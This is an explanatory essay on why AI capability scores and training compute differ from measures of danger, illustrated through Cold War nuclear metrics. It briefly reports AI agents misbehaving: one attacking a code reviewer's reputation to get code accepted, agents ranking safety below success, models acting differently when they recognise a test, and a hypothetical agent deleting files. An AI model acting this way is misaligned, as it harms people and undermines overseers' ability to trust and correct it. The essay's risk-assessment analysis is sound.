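# Capability metrics and danger metrics in AI risk assessment

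## What is the difference between measuring capability and measuring danger?

A capability metric measures what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, or the inputs that give it that ability. Familiar examples are benchmark scores, which compare models on a fixed set of tasks, and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A danger metric measures how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Developers routinely publish capability metrics with a new model, but danger metrics for AI are rare, and the few that exist rely heavily on expert judgement.

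The difference between capability and danger matters to a company deciding whether to release a model and to governments assessing the threat from a rival's AI programme. Governments in the Cold War had a similar problem, because they could count warheads and megatons but still had to guess whether anyone would use the weapons.

Some industries have danger metrics. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, object that AI companies' safety frameworks contain no such metric. The frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which the paper calls "only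 the source of risk".

### The basic terms

A family's large guard dog can illustrate how these terms differ. The dog's *capability* is what it can do when it tries or when its owner sets it on someone, including how fast it can run, how hard it can bite and whether it can clear the garden fence. Its *propensity* to bite is how often it bites when it could do something else, such as bark or walk away. *Alignment* is the degree to which the dog's aims and conduct match what the family wants. A guard dog that rarely bites can still be badly aligned, for example if it is friendly to burglars. The *deployment context* is everything around the dog, including who holds the leash, whether it wears a muzzle and whether the postman has to cross the garden. *Destructive potential* is how badly a bite would injure someone, regardless of how likely a bite is. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a bite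 with its severity.

A vet could measure a dog's bite force in an afternoon. Somebody would have to watch the dog for a long time to learn its propensity to bite, and would also have to know the street where it lives to assess the risk.

An AI system's capability is what it can do when it or its user tries, and more capability never hurts performance. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that a propensity, or tendency, can instead be too strong or too weak for the task. An assistant that avoids every risk will fail at some tasks, and so will a reckless one. They also describe a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, even though it is able to find the best allocation. In their experiments, systems with similar capabilities differed in propensity, and these differences were predictably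 reflected in their performance.

Alignment is harder to define. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, says the literature uses several incompatible definitions. A common one covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour. But scientists do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if they have any, so in practice researchers work on the behaviour. Alignment therefore has no unit of measurement. Researchers can at least try to measure one part of it, propensity, by counting how often a system does a particular thing.

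Deployment context includes more than the technical safeguards around a model. The *Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a company that finds worrying behaviour in its system, where the resulting risk depends partly on whether staff have a way to report it to senior management. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires providers to examine a model's propensities and affordances (roughly, what its surroundings let it do) as well as its capabilities.

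### Risk as a sum

For a definition of risk, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, go to safety engineering. An international standard for product safety, ISO/IEC Guide 51, combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm. An older paper by Kaplan and Garrick, from 1981, asks what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. In arithmetic this becomes a sum over scenarios:

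expected loss = Σ (probability of a scenario × loss if it happens)

An analyst lists the ways things could go wrong, multiplies the probability of each happening in a year by the loss it would cause, and adds up the products. For events that can happen many times a year, the analyst uses the expected number of events instead of the probability. The result is an expected loss per year, in dollars or lives.

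The same sum can come from many small losses or from a small chance of a very large one. A thousand thefts of $10,000 each year add up to $10 million, which is also the expected annual loss from a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster, yet few governments would treat the two alike. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate a whole distribution of outcomes, which gives the chance that annual damage will exceed a given amount.

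What goes into the sum depends on where the harm comes from. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm and the system may work exactly as designed, from misalignment, in which the system pursues something other than what people intended. Many real cases mix the two. For misuse the expected loss breaks down like this:

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

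Murray and colleagues further split the number of attempts into how many people or groups try and how often each tries in a year. They also split the probability of success into a probability for each step of an attack.

In a hypothetical example, criminals use a model in 1,000 attempts a year to break into company networks. 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. The developer then adds account checks and monitoring that stop 90% of the attempts. Of the 100 that get through, one succeeds, so the expected loss falls to $1 million a year, even though the model and its score on a benchmark of hacking skill have not changed.

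With the same safeguards, a stronger model that doubles the success rate to 2% would produce an expected loss of $2 million. That is a fifth of the expected loss from the weaker model without safeguards, so ranking the two by benchmark score would get the order of danger backwards. This example assumes that the safeguards stop attackers at random. If they mostly stop clumsy attackers who would have failed anyway, the remaining attempts will succeed more often, and the loss will fall by much less than nine tenths.

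*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) combines the rates at which Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused harmful test requests with the frequency of such requests in logs of real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, a difference of less than three percentage points. But people ask for hateful or toxic material nearly three times as often as they make self-harm requests. By the paper's estimate, about 1 in 100,000 queries is a self-harm request that gets through, compared with 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. More of that gap comes from how often people ask than from how often the model complies. The calculation doesn't account for how much harm results, so it estimates exposure, which is only part of risk.

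Misaligned behaviour needs a different breakdown, because no human attacker makes an attempt:

expected loss = opportunities × propensity × chance that safeguards fail × loss per failure

Opportunities are the occasions on which the system could do the harmful thing. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, has access to a company's files. It has an opportunity each time deleting some of them would get its task done faster. Propensity is the share of those opportunities on which it deletes the files. If it does, the safeguards may or may not catch the deletion in time.

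A capability score supplies some of this information, and in misuse perhaps more than the bare formula suggests. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of uplift, meaning what AI adds to attackers' existing abilities. Attacks may succeed more often, attackers may launch more of them, and they may target richer and better-defended victims. A capable model can therefore raise every factor in the misuse formula, but its capability alone doesn't determine any of them. The number of attempts also depends on how many people want to break into networks, the success rate on the defenders, and the loss on what the victim has to lose. With misaligned behaviour, a more capable agent will probably be given more work and may be better at evading its safeguards, but its propensity to misbehave is a separate property. Touzet and colleagues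 accordingly treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, never as its output.

Measuring capability would be enough on its own only if a system could neither do a certain kind of harm nor help anyone else do it. Its contribution to that risk would then be zero, whatever its propensities. This is the best argument for putting capability tests first, but it depends on tests that can show a capability is absent. The *Singapore Consensus* judged in 2025 that existing tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. The document adds that once a system has the capability, judging the likelihood of harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it.

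### Capability times intent

Students of international conflict arrived at a similar product long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer wrote:

threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Perceived threat falls to zero if either capability or intent does. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, compares the formula with the ordinary risk rating of probability times impact. Capability corresponds roughly to impact, and intent to probability. Singer was writing about disarmament and wanted states to hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would have reduced capability. Greenhough observes that intent disappeared instead, with the fall of the Soviet Union.

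*Rethinking threat* (Vandepeer, 2011) documents that intelligence agencies thought about threats this way well before Singer wrote it down, and continued to do so for the next five decades. Capability and intent were never equally easy to assess. Around 1950, American and British analysts agreed about Soviet capabilities but disagreed about Soviet intentions. Intent also has no unit, so multiplying it by capability makes the formula look more precise than it is. Vandepeer also argues that the model, which was made for clearly defined states, is too simple for terrorists and other non-state actors, who are often hard even to identify.

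That complaint also applies to AI misuse. When a user is the source of harm, the intent is still a person's, as it was for Singer, but there may be millions of users and the developer knows little about most of them. In place of intent, an analyst can at best estimate the number of attempts, based on how many users will try something harmful and how often.

When an AI system is itself the source of harm, propensity takes the place of intent, and the system needs no malice. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents, treats the agent as the threat actor and its motive as reasoning that ranks safety constraints below efficiency or success. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems escaping human control, describes an agent instructed to get its code accepted. When a reviewer rejected the code, the agent tried to damage the reviewer's reputation.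 An analyst looking for a hostile goal would have found only the goal of getting the code approved. Analysts can often infer human goals from ideology, money or past conduct, but they cannot count on doing the same with an AI agent.

Propensity is easier to measure than intent because it is a frequency. Researchers can put the same model into the same situation ten thousand times and count how often it behaves a certain way, which nobody could do with the Soviet leadership. However, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

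Another approach is to assume a propensity for harm instead of measuring it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety argument known as the RobotCorp case with British government guidance on disloyal employees, which names capability, opportunity and motivation as the precursors of harmful behaviour. The case covers capability and opportunity but has little on motivation. It assumes that the AI is misaligned and relies mainly on monitoring and controls to catch what it does. In terms of the formula above, this sets propensity at a pessimistic value, so the argument rests on the chance that safeguards fail. This is a sensible way to design safeguards, but it gives at best an upper limit on danger, and that limit is the same for a system that would never misbehave as for one that would misbehave at every opportunity.

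Megatons measure destructive potential, which belongs on the capability side of Singer's formula. Refinements such as equivalent megatonnage, which tracks the area a blast destroys, come closer to measuring actual damage. AI metrics mostly measure ability, which is a step further from damage, because a score on hacking tasks cannot be converted into dollars lost without specifying the victims and their defences. Many tests called safety benchmarks have a related weakness. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, concludes that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

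Neither megatons nor AI metrics measure the likelihood of harm. Robert Jervis wrote in *Deterrence and Perception*, a study of how states misread one another, that judging what would count as harm is generally easier than estimating whether an opponent will carry out a threat. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even", while some estimates of the dead in a nuclear exchange ran above 200 million (Stigler 2016). The estimates of the dead could at least draw on warheads, yields and city populations, but the odds were Kennedy's own judgement.

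## How directly do megatons and warhead counts measure nuclear danger?

Megatons measure a warhead's energy and, after one correction, give a good estimate of the area its blast would destroy. Estimating deaths from that area requires further assumptions about cities, shelters, fires and wind. Nobody has found a way to estimate the probability of a war from any count of weapons.

### From energy to destroyed area

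The yield of a nuclear weapon is the energy it releases, measured by the amount of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT and a megaton to 1 million tons. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 0.015 megatons, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2025).

Destruction does not rise in step with energy. A blast spreads in every direction, so its energy has to fill a volume, and volume grows with the cube of distance. To produce the same blast pressure twice as far away, a weapon needs eight times the energy. The radius of destruction therefore grows with the cube root of yield. But cities are spread over a surface, and the area inside the radius grows with the radius squared, so destroyed area grows with yield to the power two thirds. Analysts call the result equivalent megatonnage:

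equivalent megatons = number of warheads × (yield in megatons)^(2/3)

One 1-megaton warhead releases as much energy as ten 100-kiloton warheads. The blast from each smaller warhead reaches 46% as far as the blast from the larger one and covers about 21.5% as much ground. If the blast areas do not overlap, the ten warheads destroy about 2.15 times the area, so they count as about 2.15 equivalent megatons, while the single warhead counts as 1. *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon*, an explainer on the website Atomic Archive, gives this relationship as one reason for the development of missiles that carry several warheads (MIRVs).

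The ratios are more trustworthy than the areas. *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon* says a 1-megaton bomb destroys 80 square miles, while Our World in Data's *Estimated destroyable area by nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* uses 20 square miles. Those areas are circles with radii of about five miles and two and a half miles. Blast pressure falls gradually with distance, so the estimated area depends on how much damage one chooses to count as destruction.

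### From destroyed area to deaths

In 1962 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, told President Kennedy that the ability to destroy about 25% of the Soviet population and more than two thirds of Soviet industry should deter an attack. His analysts then estimated how many nuclear warheads this would take.

Two of those analysts, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, published figures in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises. If the United States delivered 100 warheads of one equivalent megaton each, they would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the Soviet population, and destroy 59% of Soviet industrial capacity. Delivering 200 would raise those percentages to 21% and 72%. The second hundred would add much less than the first, and beyond 200 the returns would diminish sharply compared with the cost.

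The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* reproduces an earlier table of McNamara's that extends to 1,600 warheads. Its rows do not match Enthoven and Smith's because it uses different assumptions.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed, with little fallout shelter | Soviet population killed, with nationwide shelters | Industrial capacity destroyed |
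|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 7% | 50% |
| 200 | 19% | 13% | 65% |
| 400 | 28% | 21% | 74% |
| 800 | 39% | 31% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 45% | 36% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 49% | 39% | 80% |

The industrial curve is nearly flat after 400 warheads, since another 1,200 add only six percentage points. Deaths keep rising, but more slowly. With little shelter, the first 100 warheads kill 25 million people, or 250,000 each, while the last 400 kill 9 million, or about 22,500 each. McNamara explained that the attacker would run out of big cities, and that beyond about 850 warheads the targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people. The curve flattens because of where Soviet citizens lived, not because of any change in the bombs.

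The conversion from megatons to deaths was also less exact than the tables suggest. For 100 one-megaton warheads, McNamara's table lists 25 million dead with little shelter and 17 million with a national shelter programme, whereas Enthoven and Smith give 37 million. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara said 400 such weapons would kill more than a third of the population and destroy half of the industry, which matches neither column of his own table.

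Politics had much to do with how much destruction was considered enough. William Kaufmann, who advised McNamara, called assured destruction a "white lie" in an interview at the National Security Archive. The Air Force wanted as many as 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara and Enthoven responded with a rule that bombers, land-based missiles and submarines should each be able to deliver 400 equivalent megatons. Kaufmann says they devised it mainly to hold off the Air Force. The war plan did not change. Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) that McNamara later lowered his criteria to destroying 20–25% of the population and half of industry. Krepon quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, as saying that McNamara settled on 1,000 missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large.

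The tables also count *delivered* warheads, meaning those that have survived any first strike, worked properly and got past the defences. Kaufmann's account of Moscow shows how the number delivered can differ from the number assigned. After the Soviets built missile defences around the city, American planners assigned perhaps 60 warheads to exhaust the interceptors and another 40 to destroy the targets. Kaufmann thought about 80 warheads would have got through, because the interceptors would probably miss often. That was twice as many as planners considered necessary to devastate the city.

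### Fire, fallout and nuclear winter

Equivalent megatonnage describes blast, but nuclear weapons also start fires. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) traces how American planners predicted damage from blast alone for decades, although fires from large weapons would often destroy more. Planners considered fire too dependent on weather and buildings to predict. Eden gives an organisational explanation, which is that the Air Force came out of the Second World War with expertise in blast damage and research money went to building on it, so planners learned to predict blast damage but not fire damage.

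Fire also scales differently. In clear air, heat weakens with the square of distance, so the radius within which it ignites things grows roughly with the square root of yield, and the area roughly in proportion to yield. On that simple model, ten 100-kiloton warheads set fire to about the same area as one 1-megaton warhead, and the advantage of 2.15 to 1 disappears. Haze and cloud complicate this, but plain megatons may be a better guide to fire than equivalent megatons.

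Neither megatons nor warhead counts are enough to measure the danger from fallout. The Natural Resources Defense Council simulated an American attack on Russia's nuclear forces that used 1,289 warheads and did not deliberately target cities. In the simulation, fallout created lethal conditions over more than 775,000 square kilometres, and between 8 and 12 million people died. The number of warheads stayed the same, but the death toll varied with the winds in different months, the kind of buildings people sheltered in, and the share of each weapon's energy that came from fission.

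Nuclear winter could also kill people far from any target. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues argued that soot from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the Earth. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the resulting famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. If those estimates are even roughly right, the Pentagon's tables omitted most of the deaths. But the estimates depend on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the atmosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, modelled a regional war in 2018 and found far less soot at those heights and no severe global cooling. Knowing the megatonnage would not resolve this disagreement, because the amount of soot depends on what burns and how fiercely.

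In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to re-examine the physical and social effects of nuclear war, from the first days to decades later. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, lists climate, radiation, public health, agriculture and the world economy among the panel's subjects. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, 144 countries voted for the resolution, including China, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. The panel's report is due in 2027. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from November, describes the scientific assessment as still being updated. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* raises the concern that even a limited exchange could have effects not covered by blast tables, such as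 higher food prices and the failure of water and power systems well outside the blast zones.

### What negotiators could count

Arms control negotiators needed numbers that each side could check from outside the other's territory. The United States and the Soviet Union had already quarrelled in 1963 over inspections for a test ban. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction without inspectors on the ground, but the images could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone.

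Even launcher counts were uncertain, especially projections. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson for the 1968 budget, McNamara gave estimates of 310 to 364 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers for 1966 and 660 to 1,000 for 1971.

The first strategic arms agreement, SALT I in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile, which they did. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, would have limited each side to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers. Critics attacked that figure as too generous to Moscow, according to The New York Review of Books. Because the warheads were hidden, the negotiators agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them.

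START I, signed in 1991, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed inspectors to check how many warheads an individual missile carried. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, but counted a heavy bomber as one warhead, even though a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Stored warheads and short-range weapons did not count. The treaty total was therefore partly an accounting convention, but it was useful because both governments accepted it. New START expired in February 2026, leaving no binding limit on the American and Russian strategic arsenals.

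### Which count mattered?

During the 1960 presidential campaign, Americans argued about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalls learning only later that the Air Force and the CIA had produced rival intelligence estimates. Kaufmann says the Soviets had a handful of intercontinental missiles that took hours to fuel, and that their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. Satellite photographs largely settled this factual dispute.

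Later disputes were harder to settle, because people who agreed on the numbers disagreed about which ones to worry about. The answer already depended partly on where people lived. McNamara's memorandum shows the United States with 934 intercontinental launchers in 1966, well ahead of the Soviets, but it also lists 709 Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles and no American ones. Those missiles mattered a great deal in Western Europe because they could reach it.

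Another measure was throw-weight, the payload a missile can lift. The Soviet SS-11 could lift 1,000 to 2,000 pounds and the SS-9 could lift 9,000 to 12,500, yet a launcher count records each as one. McNamara considered a hypothetical SS-9 with six warheads of 3 megatons each. That missile would count as one launcher, six warheads, 18 megatons or about 12.5 equivalent megatons, depending on the measure. American critics of the SALT agreements stressed throw-weight because a large missile could be fitted with more warheads later.

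Megatonnage was a poor guide to how the American threat was changing. The total yield of the US stockpile fell by 75% between 1960 and 1983, according to the Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, while the number of weapons fell by only 30% between 1967 and 1983. Yield fell mainly because better accuracy made multi-megaton warheads unnecessary for many missions, so the decline gave Soviet planners little reason to think their silos were safer.

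Against a hardened silo, a warhead has to land close. Analysts therefore used a measure called counter-military potential, which divides equivalent megatonnage by the square of the typical miss distance:

counter-military potential = (yield in megatons)^(2/3) ÷ (miss distance)²

Doubling the yield multiplies the result by 1.59, and cutting the miss distance by 20% multiplies it by 1.56. Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* reported that the Pentagon's working assumption was that a 20% improvement in accuracy was worth a doubling of yield. Halving the miss distance is worth an eightfold increase in yield. Such precision matters much less for attacks on cities. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concludes that small errors in the estimated yield or accuracy of Soviet weapons made little difference to civilian losses because those losses were already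 so uncertain.

Even the better formula leaves out what the opponent does. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, points out that a missile may threaten a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch but lose that ability when the other side hardens the silo to 2,000. The order of attack matters too. The Soviets kept a larger share of their force in land-based missiles, so they would have lost proportionally more in an American first strike. But in a Soviet first strike, those same missiles carried enough accurate warheads to aim two at every American silo.

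By the late 1970s the argument had shifted to a "window of vulnerability". Paul Nitze, a veteran American official, held that the Soviets could destroy most American land-based missiles and keep enough warheads in reserve to deter any reply. He argued that they could then use the prospect of such an attack for blackmail. Richard Garwin, McGeorge Bundy and others answered that the strike would fail, and that even if it succeeded, no Soviet leader could count on the Americans not to retaliate. The disagreement was partly technical, about reliability and accuracy, and partly about what frightened leaders would do after millions of deaths, which nobody could determine from an inventory of missiles.

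### The chance of war

McNamara's memorandum gives costs in dollars, launchers in ranges and payloads in pounds. He calls nuclear war "unlikely" while American retaliatory forces are secure, and a surprise attack in normal times "especially unlikely", but he gives no numerical probability for either.

He does estimate what a war would do under different circumstances. For 1976 he assumed a Soviet force of 1,000 intercontinental missiles, 211 submarine-launched missiles and 46 heavy bombers. If the Soviets attacked both military targets and cities, 22–45% of Americans would die. If they held back from attacking cities, the initial attack would kill 2–4%. Deaths from the same arsenal could differ tenfold depending on whether the Soviets chose to attack cities.

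A larger arsenal could raise or lower the probability of a nuclear attack. More missiles on submarines, where an enemy cannot easily find them, may make an attack less likely because retaliation is certain. More accurate missiles in vulnerable silos may make one more likely because each side gains by firing first. A warhead count does not distinguish between these cases. More warheads do not always raise the expected loss, because they affect the opponent's decision as well as the damage. In the misuse and misalignment sums for AI, by contrast, a higher chance of success or a higher propensity always raises the expected loss if everything else stays the same.

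Jervis points out that it is easier to judge how much harm a threat would do than whether an opponent will carry it out, which helps explain why Nitze and Bundy could not settle their argument. Both sides could study the effects of a warhead on a city, but to judge whether the other government would fire it, they had to know what that government valued, what it feared and what it thought of them. Jervis also describes how people fit new information to their existing beliefs. Officials will see a new missile as preparation for attack if they think the enemy is aggressive, or as defence if they think the enemy is frightened. McNamara wrote at the time that the Soviets seemed to view American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans viewed theirs.

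Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines how governments judged their rivals' intentions, using British assessments of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. Political leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, such as those from Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Intelligence agencies relied more on the rival's military inventory, which they had the staff and equipment to track. Analysts who infer intent from capability count the same missiles twice when they apply Singer's formula, which multiplies capability by intent.

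Some evidence about Soviet intentions emerged after the Cold War. Pavel Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), reports that senior Soviet officers who had worked on military planning in the 1970s and 1980s strongly supported the view that their country had not sought a first-strike capability. Their recollections are not proof, since they had reasons to present their plans as defensive. The United States had already responded to the supposed window of vulnerability with the MX missile, the Trident II and a missile defence programme before anyone could ask the officers.

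## What do training compute and benchmark scores measure?

Training compute measures how much computation was used to train a model, while a benchmark score measures how well the trained model performs on a test. The score is therefore a more direct measure of capability, but compute is easier to count, and outsiders can check it, as they could check the number of Soviet missile silos.

### Counting operations

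The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed for a week, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Multiplying this by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives the total for a training run. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a careful estimate also requires multiplying by the share of peak speed they achieve.

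A developer can also work out the total from the design of the model, before switching on any chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that the model learns from. Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

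For a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 A100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about 58 days to do that much arithmetic. An outsider who knew the number of chips, the training dates and a typical utilization rate would get roughly the same total without seeing the model or its data.

### Why compute has tracked capability

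A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. Researchers at Baidu and then at OpenAI found that loss falls in a regular way as developers add data, parameters and compute. These regularities are called scaling laws. Later work on the Chinchilla models showed how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how these results made training compute look like a one-number summary of how advanced a model was.

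Lower loss usually brought better performance on useful tasks, though not smoothly. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a while, and on others an ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the best available number for deciding which general-purpose models regulators should look at first. A developer can estimate it before training starts, in time to take precautions such as protecting the model from theft. Companies that rent out chips can confirm the estimate without learning how the model works. Compute is also hard to game, because using less of it with the same methods produces a worse model. By contrast, a developer trying to avoid regulation might lower a particular benchmark score without making the model much less capable.

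Heim and Koessler called training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Suppose, for illustration, that each were 0.8 and compute affected risk only through this chain. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Nobody can calculate the real figure, because that would require a measure of risk. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted to use compute only as a first filter, to select models for closer testing.

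### What now weakens the link

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. Heim and Koessler expected this change to be gradual, but it may be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. That figure covers progress from every cause, not only better algorithms, but AI that does research is more likely to improve methods than to produce more chips.

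Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes training compute a less reliable measure of capability. If a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then uses its answers to train a small one with 10^24, the small model's total is only 10^24, even though it gains some of the benefit of the larger run. That run may have taken place at another company in another country. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models trained on written reasoning from its much larger model, R1.

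Work done after the main training run causes a similar problem. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving it out of the compute count, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after the main run can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A regulator who counted only the main run would miss most of that gain. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded, has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

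Capability also depends on how much computation a user uses to run the model. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts and a program can check the answers. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, with no change in training compute.

Real attempts are less independent than this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results, though letting a model reason for longer on each attempt can help on tasks it would otherwise fail every time.

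Some dangerous systems need very little compute. Gupta and Reddie point to the Ukrainian military, which uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. They also mention Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a system to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. These examples rule out using compute to measure military danger from AI in general. They don't refute Heim and Koessler, who were writing about general-purpose models and wanted other rules for narrow ones.

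### Counting what can be counted

*The LLM Mirage* mainly argues that once American officials had a number to work with, they replaced a contested question about harm with a question about infrastructure. To measure the danger, they would first have had to settle which uses of AI amount to weapons, and people disagree about that. They could count chips and operations without settling it. As Gupta and Reddie put it, "the proxy of compute steadily became the objective".

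Gupta and Reddie cite a series of reversals in US export controls as evidence. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued rules, based mainly on compute, for exporting advanced chips and trained models. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the government allowed sales of H200-class chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. They argue that because officials had never said exactly what the controls should prevent, nobody had to show that the danger had changed before relaxing them.

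This argument is persuasive about the quality of the debate but less so about the cause of the reversal, because a new administration with different priorities could have dropped a well-defined rule too. Cold War treaty counts were also partly accounting conventions, and they were still useful. But the SALT negotiators already knew what a warhead did to a city, so they had some idea of what their counts left out.

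Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponisation by a person's intent or a system's demonstrated capability, and testing for it with benchmarks that evaluators keep updating. Regulators would then use test results instead of chip counts.

### How a benchmark score is made

Testers give each benchmark task to the model, often inside a *scaffold*, which is software that lets the model run commands and use tools. A program, a person or another model marks the result. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right, averaged over several attempts.

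Subtracting one benchmark score from another can mislead, because the difference depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks. Suppose Model A can solve only easy tasks, Model B can solve easy and medium tasks, and Model C can solve all tasks. Two organisations each test the three models on a benchmark of 100 tasks, but they choose different mixes of easy, medium and hard tasks.

| | 60 easy, 30 medium, 10 hard | 20 easy, 20 medium, 60 hard |
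|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% |
| Model B | 90% | 40% |
| Model C | 100% | 100% |

Both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, but the step from A to B is three times as large as the step from B to C on the first benchmark and a third as large on the second. The models are the same, so neither benchmark can settle which step was really bigger. Scores like these are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank things but don't measure how far apart they are. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts them with degrees Celsius, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. He argues that AI capability has no such scale, so a claim that progress is exponential, or that it has hit a wall, may reflect the scale more than the models.

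Equal increases in a score can also have very different consequences. Suppose a job has ten stages and the model must get every one right. If its success rate on each stage rises from 50% to 60%, its chance of finishing the whole job rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. If the rate rises from 90% to 100%, the chance rises from 35% to 100%. For other purposes, the first few points matter most. A model that solved 1% of the great open problems in science would be extraordinary, and an increase from 50% to 51% would matter much less.

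Educational testers have a partial remedy called item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together. In a simple version,

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

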